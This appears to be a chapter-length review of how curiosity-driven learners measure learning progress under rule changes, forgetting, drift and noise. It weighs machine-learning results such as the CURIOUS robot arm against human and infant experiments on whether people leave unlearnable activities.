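Every activity so far has kept the same rules and the same amount of noise. The argument that a learner will lose interest in noise depends on this, because the noise floor cancels only if it is the same in both errors.

Suppose the true probabilities change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ while the learner's model changes from *q*₁ to *q*₂. The expected fall in log-loss is then

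*L*₁ − *L*₂ = [*D*(*p*₁‖*q*₁) − *D*(*p*₂‖*q*₂)] + [*H*(*p*₁) − *H*(*p*₂)]

If the environment is fixed, the first bracket measures learning and the second is zero. If the environment changes, the first bracket also depends on how far the truth has moved, and the second is the change in the noise floor. The learner can calculate only the total from its record of errors.

### When a rule changes

Suppose the learner has mastered the learnable activity and the rule behind it suddenly changes. The error rate jumps back to 0.5, and with practice it would fall by 0.005 per trial, as it did the first time. The learner has 100 trials of useful practice ahead, so it should go back to the activity.

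Signed progress drives the learner away instead. With 43-trial windows, the older window is full of correct guesses when mistakes start to enter the newer one. A single wrong guess lowers the estimate from 0 to −0.023, which ranks the activity below a fair coin's average. A learner that follows the estimate will leave, and the estimate will stay negative because the learner makes no more guesses there. If the learner stayed, the expected estimate would fall to −0.39 after 43 trials and turn positive only after about 69, when the learner had relearned two-thirds of the activity.

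Absolute progress turns that −0.39 into a strong reason to stay with the activity. But around trial 69 the expected estimate rises through zero, and for several trials the activity looks no more promising than a coin, although the error rate is still about 0.155. Choosing at random some of the time would normally get the learner past this point.

### When the learner forgets

A neural network can lose one skill while it trains on another because both depend on the same weights, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The environment hasn't changed, but the learner's model of the neglected activity has got worse, so signed progress there is negative once the learner measures it. That may not happen for a long time, because the learner gets no new error measurements from an activity it neglects. Its progress estimate for a mastered skill therefore stays at zero while the skill decays. Taking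 the absolute value of progress doesn't help until the learner tests the skill again.

The system that Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, describe does both. It controls a simulated robot arm at a table with two cubes, and its goals come in groups: reaching a point, pushing a cube, placing a cube in the air or on the table, and stacking. In 10% of episodes the agent tests itself on a goal from a random group, without the random actions it otherwise adds in order to explore. With four groups, each gets a test about once in 40 episodes. Progress *LP* is the two-window difference in success rate on these tests. With *N* groups, the chance of choosing group *i* is

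ε/*N* + (1 − ε) · |*LP*ᵢ| / Σ|*LP*ⱼ|

where ε is the share of choices left to chance. The agent uses the same probabilities to decide which stored experiences to train on again.

In one run, success at placing the cube dropped after about 80,000 episodes. Absolute progress for that group rose, and the agent practised it more. Colas and colleagues couldn't trigger forgetting on demand, so they ran a second test with a simulated sensor fault. After 237,500 episodes they shifted the perceived position of one cube for the rest of the run, which spoiled one of the four skills. Over 10 runs, agents guided by absolute progress recovered 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for agents that chose groups at random.

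This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but Colas and colleagues compared it only with random choice. A signed version with the same self-tests would have lost interest at first, then regained it once randomly chosen practice started to improve the arm's aim. We don't know how much slower that would have been.

They also added up to seven groups of goals involving cubes that moved at random out of the arm's reach. The advantage over random choice grew with the number of these groups. But the arm could never achieve these goals, even by luck, just as the walking robot could never complete its impossible courses. If the arm sometimes succeeded by luck in one group and had mastered everything else, that group would get almost all the non-random choices, because the formula depends on each group's share of the total measured progress and the other shares would be close to zero.

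### When the target keeps drifting

When the environment drifts steadily, the learner never finishes learning, yet its error stays flat. Suppose it tracks a number that changes at every step by a random amount with variance 1. It sees only noisy readings of the number, with random measurement errors that also have variance 1, and has to predict the next reading.

Let *P* be the variance of the ideal learner's uncertainty about the number just before a reading. The reading reduces this variance to *P*/(*P* + 1), and the next step of drift adds 1. The uncertainty settles where the two balance:

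*P* = *P*/(*P* + 1) + 1

This gives *P*² = *P* + 1, so *P* is about 1.62. The expected squared prediction error stays at *P* plus the measurement variance, or about 2.62, so learning progress is zero.

Each reading still cuts the variance from 1.62 to 0.62. For normal distributions, the information gain is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two variances, ½ ln(1.62/0.62), or about 0.48 nats. The learner loses the same amount of information to drift before the next reading.

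No choice of window or sign will fix this. If the drift and the measurement errors are normally distributed, the settled learner's prediction errors are independent and normal with variance 2.62. Pure normal noise with that variance would produce statistically identical errors, so the learner can't distinguish the two cases from its errors alone. It also has to check whether its model keeps changing, because the model must keep adjusting to the drift to maintain its accuracy, while the best prediction for pure noise stays the same.

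Comparing the current model with an older copy on the same outcomes does reveal the difference. A copy that is *k* steps out of date has an expected squared error of 2.62 + *k*, so the current model's expected error is always lower by *k*.

Whether zero is the wrong reward for drift depends on the learner's purpose. Further practice will never bring the expected squared error below 2.62, so a learner meant only to improve its predictions has no reason to stay. A learner that needs to know the current value has a reason to keep taking readings, because its expected squared error grows to 11.62 ten steps after the last one. But a reward for information about the current value never runs out. It provides about 480 nats over 1,000 readings, so it could hold an agent on a useless drifting number as firmly as a reward for prediction error holds one on static. If the reward covered only information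 about the fixed rules of the drift, the agent would lose interest after learning them.

Studies of people may need the same distinction. Earlier work had used "learning progress" for different measures, so *Guiding Curiosity* (2026), a study of young children's free play with new toys, examines performance increase and information gain separately.

### When only the noise changes

In the opposite case, the error changes even though nothing can be learned. Suppose a learner already predicts the average of a random quantity perfectly, and the variance of that quantity alternates between 1 and 4. The learner's expected squared error then also alternates between 1 and 4.

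| Progress measure | Variance falls from 4 to 1 | Variance rises from 1 to 4 | Average per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Clipped | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Absolute | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The errors really do change by 3, so more trials within each phase won't remove these rewards, although windows that each cover a whole cycle would. Even signed progress rewards the learner whenever the noise falls. If the noise falls for good, the learner keeps a reward of 3 even though it has learned nothing.

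No fixed weighting between signed and absolute progress can reward a rise in error after a rule change without also rewarding noise. Suppose each fall in error counts in full and each rise is multiplied by a weight λ, which is −1 for signed progress, 0 for clipped progress and 1 for absolute progress. The average reward per change in the noise is then 1.5(1 + λ), which is positive for any λ above −1. Any such weight also rewards the chance fluctuations of a fair coin.

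### The dispute over absolute values

In research on human curiosity, *Curiosity and the dynamics of optimal exploration* (Poli, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2024) reviewed computational models of exploration and gave learning progress a central role. According to a commentary by Chartouny and colleagues, the review uses signed progress, the earlier prediction error minus the later one.

Chartouny and colleagues object that this makes a learner avoid whatever has just become unpredictable, when it should explore more. They recommend the absolute difference instead, arguing that it works better for machines and describes people more accurately.

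The evidence cited from machines is CURIOUS for forgetting and, for changes of task, Chartouny and colleagues' replication of the grid experiments by Lopes and colleagues. In those experiments, the margin for uncertainty probably served the purpose that absolute values would serve elsewhere. Neither source shows whether a signed measure with regular tests would have been enough.

Their main evidence on people comes from *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity* (Collins and Koechlin, 2012). The 22 participants saw one of three digits at a time and pressed one of four buttons. For each digit, one button gave a reward 90% of the time and the others 10%. The best buttons changed without warning every 36 to 54 trials. Just after a change, about 5% of responses were exploratory, meaning neither the old best response nor the new one. This share peaked at about 40% three or four trials later and then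 fell back to 5%. Correct responses rose from about 2% to 90% in about 30 trials.

So people explore when a familiar rule fails, but this result is weak evidence about how a rise in error affects the choice between activities. The participants explored buttons within a single task and couldn't switch to another. Each correct answer was also likely to earn them money, so even a learner with no curiosity would have tried other buttons.

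Chartouny and colleagues also cite a 2015 experiment by Stahl and Feigenson, in which infants explored objects that had surprised them and learned more about those objects. A reward for raw prediction error would produce the same behaviour, so the result doesn't favour absolute progress in particular.

The most direct comparison Chartouny and colleagues cite is by Sayalı, Heling and Cools (2023). They report that absolute progress explained behaviour and pupil size significantly better than signed progress in that study. An earlier version, *Pupillary dynamics of optimal effort* (2021), explains the set-up. The researchers analysed 36 people doing sums at four levels of difficulty, adjusted so that each person should get about 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% right. Everyone did 16 sums at each level and rated their sense of flow, or absorption in the task, after every eight.

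Flow was higher at both intermediate levels than for the easiest sums. The 2021 measure of progress was the trial-to-trial change in how far the result exceeded the person's expected accuracy. Greater progress was associated with a smaller pupil before the cue announcing the next sum, but not significantly with the pupil's response to the cue. Radboudumc (2023), the medical centre in Nijmegen, reports that learning progress partly explained the link between challenge and flow in the published study.

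Absolute values can produce a link like this without any learning. If someone gets each sum right with probability *p*, two successive results differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That probability is 0 for the easiest sums, 0.375 when *p* is 75% or 25%, and 0.5 when *p* is 50%. The average absolute change is therefore highest at intermediate difficulty even if nobody improves, while the signed change averages zero at every level. Chartouny and colleagues describe the published measure as the absolute difference in percentage correct, and chance also changes that percentage most at intermediate difficulty. A better fit for absolute progress could therefore reflect a preference for uncertain results. The participants also didn't choose which level to practise, and the rules of addition stayed the same throughout.

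Some evidence from human studies supports the signed measure. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* found that people were more likely to stay in an environment while their prediction error was falling quickly, and to leave as the improvement slowed. But where errors mostly fall with practice, signed and absolute progress are nearly equal, so this finding can't distinguish between them. Chartouny and colleagues call for experiments that compare the formulas on the same human task.

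Rewarding a machine for absolute progress helps only when something changes, but it also rewards noise at every comparison. If a rule change raises the error on a learnable activity by 0.5 and the learner brings it back down, the absolute changes add up to 1. A fair coin tossed in blocks of 20 produces the same total after about eight comparisons. Absolute values therefore suit a robot whose skills often decay and who rarely reaches its goals by luck, as in CURIOUS, but they are a poor choice for an agent with a noisy television in the room.

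### Telling a change from bad luck

A learner can respond to rises in error without rewarding all of them. Change detection tests whether recent errors are larger or more frequent than they would be if nothing had changed. In Collins and Koechlin's task, the best button failed one time in ten even when nothing had changed, so a single failure was weak evidence of a change.

A learner might expect the rule to change on 3% of trials, roughly the rate in that experiment, and keep pressing the button that was best under the old rule. The button fails with probability 0.1 if the rule is the same and 0.9 if it has changed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a change is about 22% after one failure, 74% after two in a row and 96% after three. These probabilities fit the timing of people's exploration fairly well.

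Collins and Koechlin's explanation is closer to this than to learning progress. In their model, PROBE, a person uses recent results to track how reliable each of a few strategies is. When none seems reliable, the person builds a new strategy, partly from old ones in memory, and tries it out. If an old strategy proves reliable before the new one does, the person drops the new one and returns to the old one. PROBE predicted participants' choices better than the three types of model Collins and Koechlin compared it with. Participants recovered faster in a session where the same three sets of best buttons kept returning, so how much a learner has to relearn after a change depends on what they have stored.

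Change detection protects the learner from most of the coin's fluctuations, because a learner that expects to be wrong half the time won't treat three mistakes in a row as a change. But it doesn't distinguish a change in the rule from an increase in noise. Suppose a learner predicts the average of readings with variance 1. If the average shifts by 1.73, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 1 + 1.73², or about 4. If the average stays the same and the variance rises to 4, the expected squared error is also 4.

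The learner can usually tell these two cases apart by the direction of the errors. After the shift, the errors average 1.73, while extra noise leaves them scattered around zero, and the average of ten noisy errors has a standard deviation of only 0.63. Autostep, the method that Linke and colleagues used to adjust step sizes, also relies on the direction of the errors. That direction is harder to use when a rule changes in a more complicated way, because it may then vary from one situation to the next.

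The learner could also treat rises and falls in error separately, using a rise only as a reason to test. After an unusual rise, it sets aside the earlier errors and practises for a fixed number of trials, which is 86 with two 43-trial windows. From then on, it follows signed progress calculated only from the new errors. Its error will usually fall if the rule has changed, but if the noise has merely grown, the progress estimate averages zero and the learner can leave. The alternating noise could still trigger a test at every rise, but each test would be limited in length and the learner would get no reward for the rise itself.

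Comparing the model with an older copy of itself avoids some of these problems without a separate alarm. When only the noise changes, both copies predict the same average, so the difference between their errors is zero. After a rule change, the current model starts to predict new outcomes better than the older one as soon as it has adapted a little. However, a forgotten skill still gives a negative result at first, because the older copy has retained more of it, and a drifting target still produces reward indefinitely.

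### Changes that the agent causes

Some changes come from the agent's own behaviour. A robot that explores less as training goes on makes fewer random movements, so its success rate rises even if it has learned nothing. Colas and colleagues avoid this by always running the agent's self-tests without exploratory noise.

An agent may also control how noisy its observations are, for example by shaking its camera or holding it still. Unless it keeps a separate error record for each action, it can earn reward from clipped or absolute progress by alternating between them, like the robot that bumps into a wall and then looks at it.

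A reading of a drifting target is more informative when the learner has waited since the last one. Each reading provides about 1.24 nats if the learner takes one every ten steps, compared with 0.48 if it takes one at every step. An agent rewarded for information per reading would therefore do well to rotate among several drifting targets, which is also a reasonable way to keep track of them all.

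Rotation is less useful when an agent's skills overwrite each other. Suppose a small network can learn either of two activities perfectly, but learning one sends its error rate on the other back to 0.5. Each time the agent switches, one error falls by 0.5 and the other rises by 0.5. The total reward for a switch is 1 under absolute progress, 0.5 under clipped progress and 0 under signed progress. An agent rewarded for absolute progress can keep switching indefinitely, relearning what it has just forgotten, while its average error is 0.25 after every switch.

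## Whether people leave unlearnable activities

Whether an artificial learner stops choosing an unlearnable activity depends on a formula that its designers wrote. Nobody knows what formula, if any, people follow, so researchers let people choose among several activities, one of which is random, and watch whether they stop choosing the random one.

### Four families of monsters

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 382 people and four families of cartoon monsters. On each trial, the participant picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right.

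In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. In the second, two features varied but only one mattered, and in the third, the food depended on both. In the fourth, the program picked the food at random every time, so neither finding a rule nor memorising the monsters would help.

Everyone practised each family for 15 trials and then made 250 free choices. They were paid $1 regardless of their score. The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as they could about all four families and said there would be a test at the end. They gave the other 186 no goal except to complete the trials.

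| Family | Share of choices, with a learning goal | Share of choices, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Second | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Hardest learnable | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

On average, people didn't leave the random family. Those without a goal chose it about 59 times, which isn't significantly below the 25% we would expect if they had no preference. Those with a goal chose it about 92 times, more than any other family.

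In principle, participants could have known quite early that no fixed rule would work. If each of the two features had two values, the random family had only four kinds of monster. After 15 practice trials, the chance that every kind had liked the same food each time it appeared was at most 1 in 2,048. But participants would need a good memory to notice a kind changing its preference, and they could still suspect a rule that depended on something else, such as the order of the trials.

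The people who stayed included good learners. Ten and colleagues counted a family as mastered once someone got 13 of 15 consecutive guesses right. Among those without a goal, the 52 people who mastered all three learnable families favoured the hardest learnable family and the random one, while those who mastered only one or two favoured the easiest. People who avoided the random family therefore often avoided difficulty in general. The best learners also lost little by staying, because they had to complete 250 trials and eventually had nothing left to learn elsewhere.

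### What the fitted weights mean

Ten and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people are sensitive to learning progress and that this steers them away from unlearnable activities. They base this on a model in which each family's attraction is

*w*₁ × share of correct guesses + *w*₂ × learning progress

The researchers calculated the share of correct guesses over the last 15 trials with that family. Progress is the absolute difference between the share correct in the first ten of those trials and in the last nine, so the two windows overlap. The more attractive a family is, the more likely a person is to choose it next. The researchers estimated both weights separately for each person and left out 17 people who hadn't mastered any family.

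The model with both terms fitted better than a model with either term alone for 71% of people with a goal and 74% of those without. On average, its fit corresponds to assigning a probability of about 38% to the family a person chose, compared with 25% for random guessing. The result held when the researchers added a term for how familiar each family was.

A better fit shows that changes in performance help predict people's choices, but it doesn't show that people seek progress. The weight can also be negative, in which case the person avoids families where their results are changing. Ten and colleagues scaled each person's pair of weights to a combined length of 1, which gave these averages:

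| Weight | With a learning goal | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct guesses | −0.232 | 0.255 |
| Learning progress | 0.062 | 0.079 |

People with a goal tended to choose families they often got wrong, while those without one tended to choose families they got right. The average weight on progress was positive but small in both groups, only about 1.5 standard errors above zero. Individual weights varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.63, so at least a sixth of people must have had negative weights, and probably many more did.

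Absolute progress also counts chance changes in performance as progress, as it does in artificial learners. It averages about 0.14 indefinitely on the random family, and performance on a learnable family would have to improve by about 2.5 percentage points per trial for the expected change to match that. A positive weight on absolute progress can therefore draw people towards the random family once they have mastered the others.

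To see what progress contributed, Ten and colleagues compared people whose weights were mostly on progress with people who mostly favoured a low share of correct guesses. The second group chose the random family far more often than the hardest learnable one, especially after about trial 80. People driven by progress showed no such preference when they had no external goal. Those with a goal showed a weaker preference, but probably still had one. If the regression slopes count trials, as their size suggests, people in this last group spent about 29 more trials on the random family than on the hardest learnable one.

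By the end, 64% of the progress-driven group had mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the other group. However, the researchers sorted people into these groups using the same choices they then compared. Someone who prefers low scores will almost certainly end up choosing the random family, where the score stays low. The comparison shows that the two patterns of choice lead to different results, but not that monitoring progress caused people to leave the random family.

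### How people might compute progress

Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer (2021) later reanalysed data from 159 people in the group without a goal, in *Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration*. They replaced the assumed 15-trial window with averages that fade with time, and estimated the rate of fading for each person.

Their models combined up to four quantities: the share of correct guesses, the variance of the feedback, and the absolute change in each. This gave 16 possible models, including one with no terms. The model that fitted best for the most people used the share of correct guesses and both kinds of change. For 92% of people, at least one new model fitted better than the old fixed-window model. That is partly because the new models had more ways to fit, although the researchers used a score that penalises extra parameters.

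Most people's recent averages seemed to cover ten trials or fewer. The longer averages they were compared with varied widely in length, mostly between 1 and 100 trials. People may differ on this, or these data may not be enough to determine how far back each person looks.

Ten and colleagues then checked which measures worked well for the 30 best learners. A good measure should stay low for the random family, start high and fall for the easy ones, and remain fairly steady for the hardest learnable one. No measure did all three. The change in the share of correct guesses stayed low for the random family when calculated with the fitted averages, as did the change in variance when calculated with fixed windows.

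They suggest that progress in reducing uncertainty may be a better guide than progress in accuracy. This would work here because the variance of the feedback, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for someone who is right with probability *p*, changes little when *p* is near 50%. A lucky run that takes the share correct from 50% to 60% lowers the variance only from 0.25 to 0.24, while a rise from 80% to 90% lowers it from 0.16 to 0.09. Measuring progress by variance would therefore filter out most of the luck in a coin toss. But it would also filter out a beginner's first improvements over chance, and it would give little protection from the bent coin, where a guess of heads is right 90% of the time.

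### Leaving when progress falls

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) studied individual decisions to leave an activity. Their 55 participants played hide-and-seek with three characters who hid behind a long hedge. Participants clicked where they thought a character would reappear, and could switch to another character at any time. The game ended once any character had hidden 35 times, after an average of 74 trials in total.

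One character's positions varied widely around an average that seldom moved. Another's positions stayed close to their average, but that average moved often. The third was in between on both spread and how often the average moved. The researchers fitted a learning model to people's clicks and measured signed progress from each guess to the next.

When progress was one standard deviation higher, people were about 12% less likely to leave (a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.96). When they chose where to go next, an increase of one standard deviation in expected progress multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 1.27. Novelty had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by 2.39, but it weakened over time.

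This is evidence about when people leave an activity, which the share of choices each activity receives can't provide. But when positions are noisy, the difference between two single errors is mostly luck, and it is low whenever the latest guess was a bad miss. People who simply tend to leave after a bad miss would produce the same result. The analysis controlled for novelty and the time since the last switch, but not for the size of the latest error.

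Errors fell over time for the other two characters but not for the noisy one, which participants also liked least. The noisy character still had an average position to learn, so it wasn't completely unlearnable. The researchers also excluded four people who never switched characters. That makes sense in a study of exploration, but it removes some of the people who might show what staying looks like.

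According to the 2022 paper, an earlier experiment by Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb in 2014 let adults choose among 64 games and asked how much they had improved. The improvement people reported didn't predict which games they chose next. They generally moved from easier to harder games and preferred new ones. People may be poor at reporting their own progress, though, so a progress signal they can't describe could still influence their choices.

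### Infants and Russian words

Infants can't report their progress or follow instructions about what to learn. In *Infants avoid 'labouring in vain' by attending more to learnable than unlearnable linguistic patterns*, Gerken, Balcomb and Minton (2011) measured how long 17-month-olds kept listening to lists of Russian words. Each trial lasted until the infant looked away from a checkerboard for two seconds. The session ended when looking time over four trials fell below half its level in the first four.

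In the learnable list, masculine and feminine words took different endings, and some words also had an extra marker of their gender. Earlier studies had shown that infants of this age can learn the pattern with those markers but not without them. The first experiment compared lists with and without the extra markers. The second compared a new learnable list, made by swapping the masculine and feminine endings, with a mixture of the original and swapped lists, in which gender no longer determined the ending. Each condition had 15 infants.

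| Experiment and list | Average trials before losing interest | Average listening time |
|---|---|---|
| First, learnable | 22.9 | 150 seconds |
| First, no markers | 14.9 | 84 seconds |
| Second, learnable | 20.5 | 115 seconds |
| Second, mixed endings | 13.6 | 64 seconds |

The differences are large, at about 0.8 standard deviations for trials and 1.1 to 1.2 for listening time, and all four are statistically significant. A preference for success probably doesn't explain them, because the infants made no guesses and received no feedback. The second experiment also makes it less likely that the infants preferred certain sounds, since the mixed list contained all the sounds in the learnable lists.

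Gerken and colleagues argue that infants have some implicit measure of their own progress. They found that listening times rose from one trial to the next slightly more often with learnable lists (3.5 times in the first eight trials) than with unlearnable ones (3.0), and they suggest that infants were making small discoveries. This is plausible, but infants might instead keep listening because they find partly predictable speech pleasant, without tracking any change in their predictions.

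The second experiment in particular calls for caution. The researchers excluded 23 infants who became fussy before losing interest and kept 30, and the mixed list had twice as many words. Infants could not choose between lists in either experiment, so the results show how long infants listen to each kind of pattern but not which they would pick.

The list without markers followed a rule that infants apparently can't learn from such a list. On average, they left it after less than a minute and a half. This was a good use of their time unless they only needed longer to learn the rule. The experiment's design assumes, based on earlier research, that they could never have learned it.

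### Fifty random pictures

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people don't leave noise. The experiment built something like a noisy television into a search for money. Participants moved among 61 pictures by pressing one of three buttons, and had to reach a rewarded picture five times. One button along the route led to a random picture from a set of 50. From there, one button led back to the route, and the other two led to another random picture from the set.

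The researchers told participants that there were rewards of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. They arranged the odds so that each person would in practice find only one of these rewards, repeatedly. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found the 2-franc reward, 19 the 3-franc reward and 17 the 4-franc reward.

People who had found only 2 francs kept exploring the random pictures, and their searches didn't get shorter over the four later rounds. People who had found more spent less time there, but some who already had the 4-franc reward still went back. Being lost doesn't explain this, because when asked to draw a map at the end, 30 of the 57 reproduced the whole path from the dead ends to the last picture before the reward.

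A model in which people seek rarely visited pictures predicted their choices best. A model in which they seek information gain came second, ahead of one in which they seek surprise. Modirshanechi and colleagues conclude that people can be drawn to noise when they can act on it, much as they keep scrolling through social media.

The 2-franc group had a good reason to keep searching, because they knew better rewards existed. The 4-franc group is a better test of curiosity, and they were less attracted to the random pictures. There was also a lot to learn about those pictures. Someone who treated every button separately would have had about 100 sets of odds to estimate, each with 50 possible outcomes, and could have kept gaining information for thousands of presses. So the experiment shows that people can stay with randomness for a long time, but not that they would do so after learning everything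 about it.

### Other reasons for leaving or staying

People who leave a random activity may do so simply because they prefer to be right. In the monster experiment, people without a goal chose the easiest family most, and their average weight on correct guesses was positive. Fatigue would have a similar effect. The easiest family was popular at the beginning and again at the end, when people were probably tired.

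People may also leave because thinking about uncertain things takes effort. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants usually chose to learn about the options they knew least about. When overall uncertainty was especially high, they turned to options they knew better. The researchers interpret this as a way of saving effort. Avoiding effort would move people away from noise even if they never noticed that they weren't improving.

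Infants' preference for moderate complexity isn't decisive evidence either. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (*The Goldilocks Effect*, 2012) found that infants attend most to sequences that are neither too simple nor too complex. But Ten and colleagues, in their 2025 review of curiosity theories, show that mechanisms based on uncertainty, familiarity or expectations of success can all produce this preference.

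Advance warning is a less likely explanation in the monster experiment. The researchers told participants only that a monster's appearance "might predict" its favourite food, not that one family was random. Participants with a learning goal had some reason to believe that all four families were learnable, since the researchers asked them to learn about every family and promised to test them on each.

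For people who expected a test, staying could have been a sensible precaution. Someone still scoring at chance after 92 trials cannot tell a random family from one with a rule that takes several hundred trials to find. If the test covers both, it may be worth spending extra time on the family with the lowest score. Ten and colleagues describe some of these people as labouring in vain. Their effort did fail, but the decision to stay may still have been reasonable.

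### What short experiments can detect

The monster experiment is well suited to testing whether people mistake luck for progress, because the random family produces lucky runs throughout. But both analyses use absolute progress, so they leave open whether signed progress would explain the choices better. Ten and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could test this without running a new experiment.

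The experiment can't show how people divide up the world, because the monsters are already sorted into families. It also can't show whether people enjoy memorising noise, because the program picks a new food every time. A family of 100 monsters, each with an arbitrary but permanent food, would test that.

The experiments are mostly too short to test slow learning. The slow activity in the earlier four-activity example needs 1,170 trials before its progress is reliably detectable, and the monster experiment had 310 trials in total, including practice. The hide-and-seek game includes change, because one character's average position moves often, but nobody could play with that character more than 35 times. That is too few to show whether people return to an activity long after its rules have changed.

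Newer designs have similar limits. The random pictures in the 2025 study kept the same odds throughout. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares language models with 175 people who chose their own goals in an alchemy game, but each person had only 144 free choices, in six blocks of 24. A plateau of 1,000 trials would last almost seven times as long.

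Adding two families to the monster experiment would help. The first is a random family that likes the same food 90% of the time. Someone who prefers to be right would stay with it, while someone who follows progress would leave soon after learning which food to pick. The second is a family whose rule takes most people several hundred trials to discover, with the choices spread over several days. If the people who leave the random families soonest also give up on this one, the tendency that protects them from noise also keeps them from learning rules that take a long time to discover.
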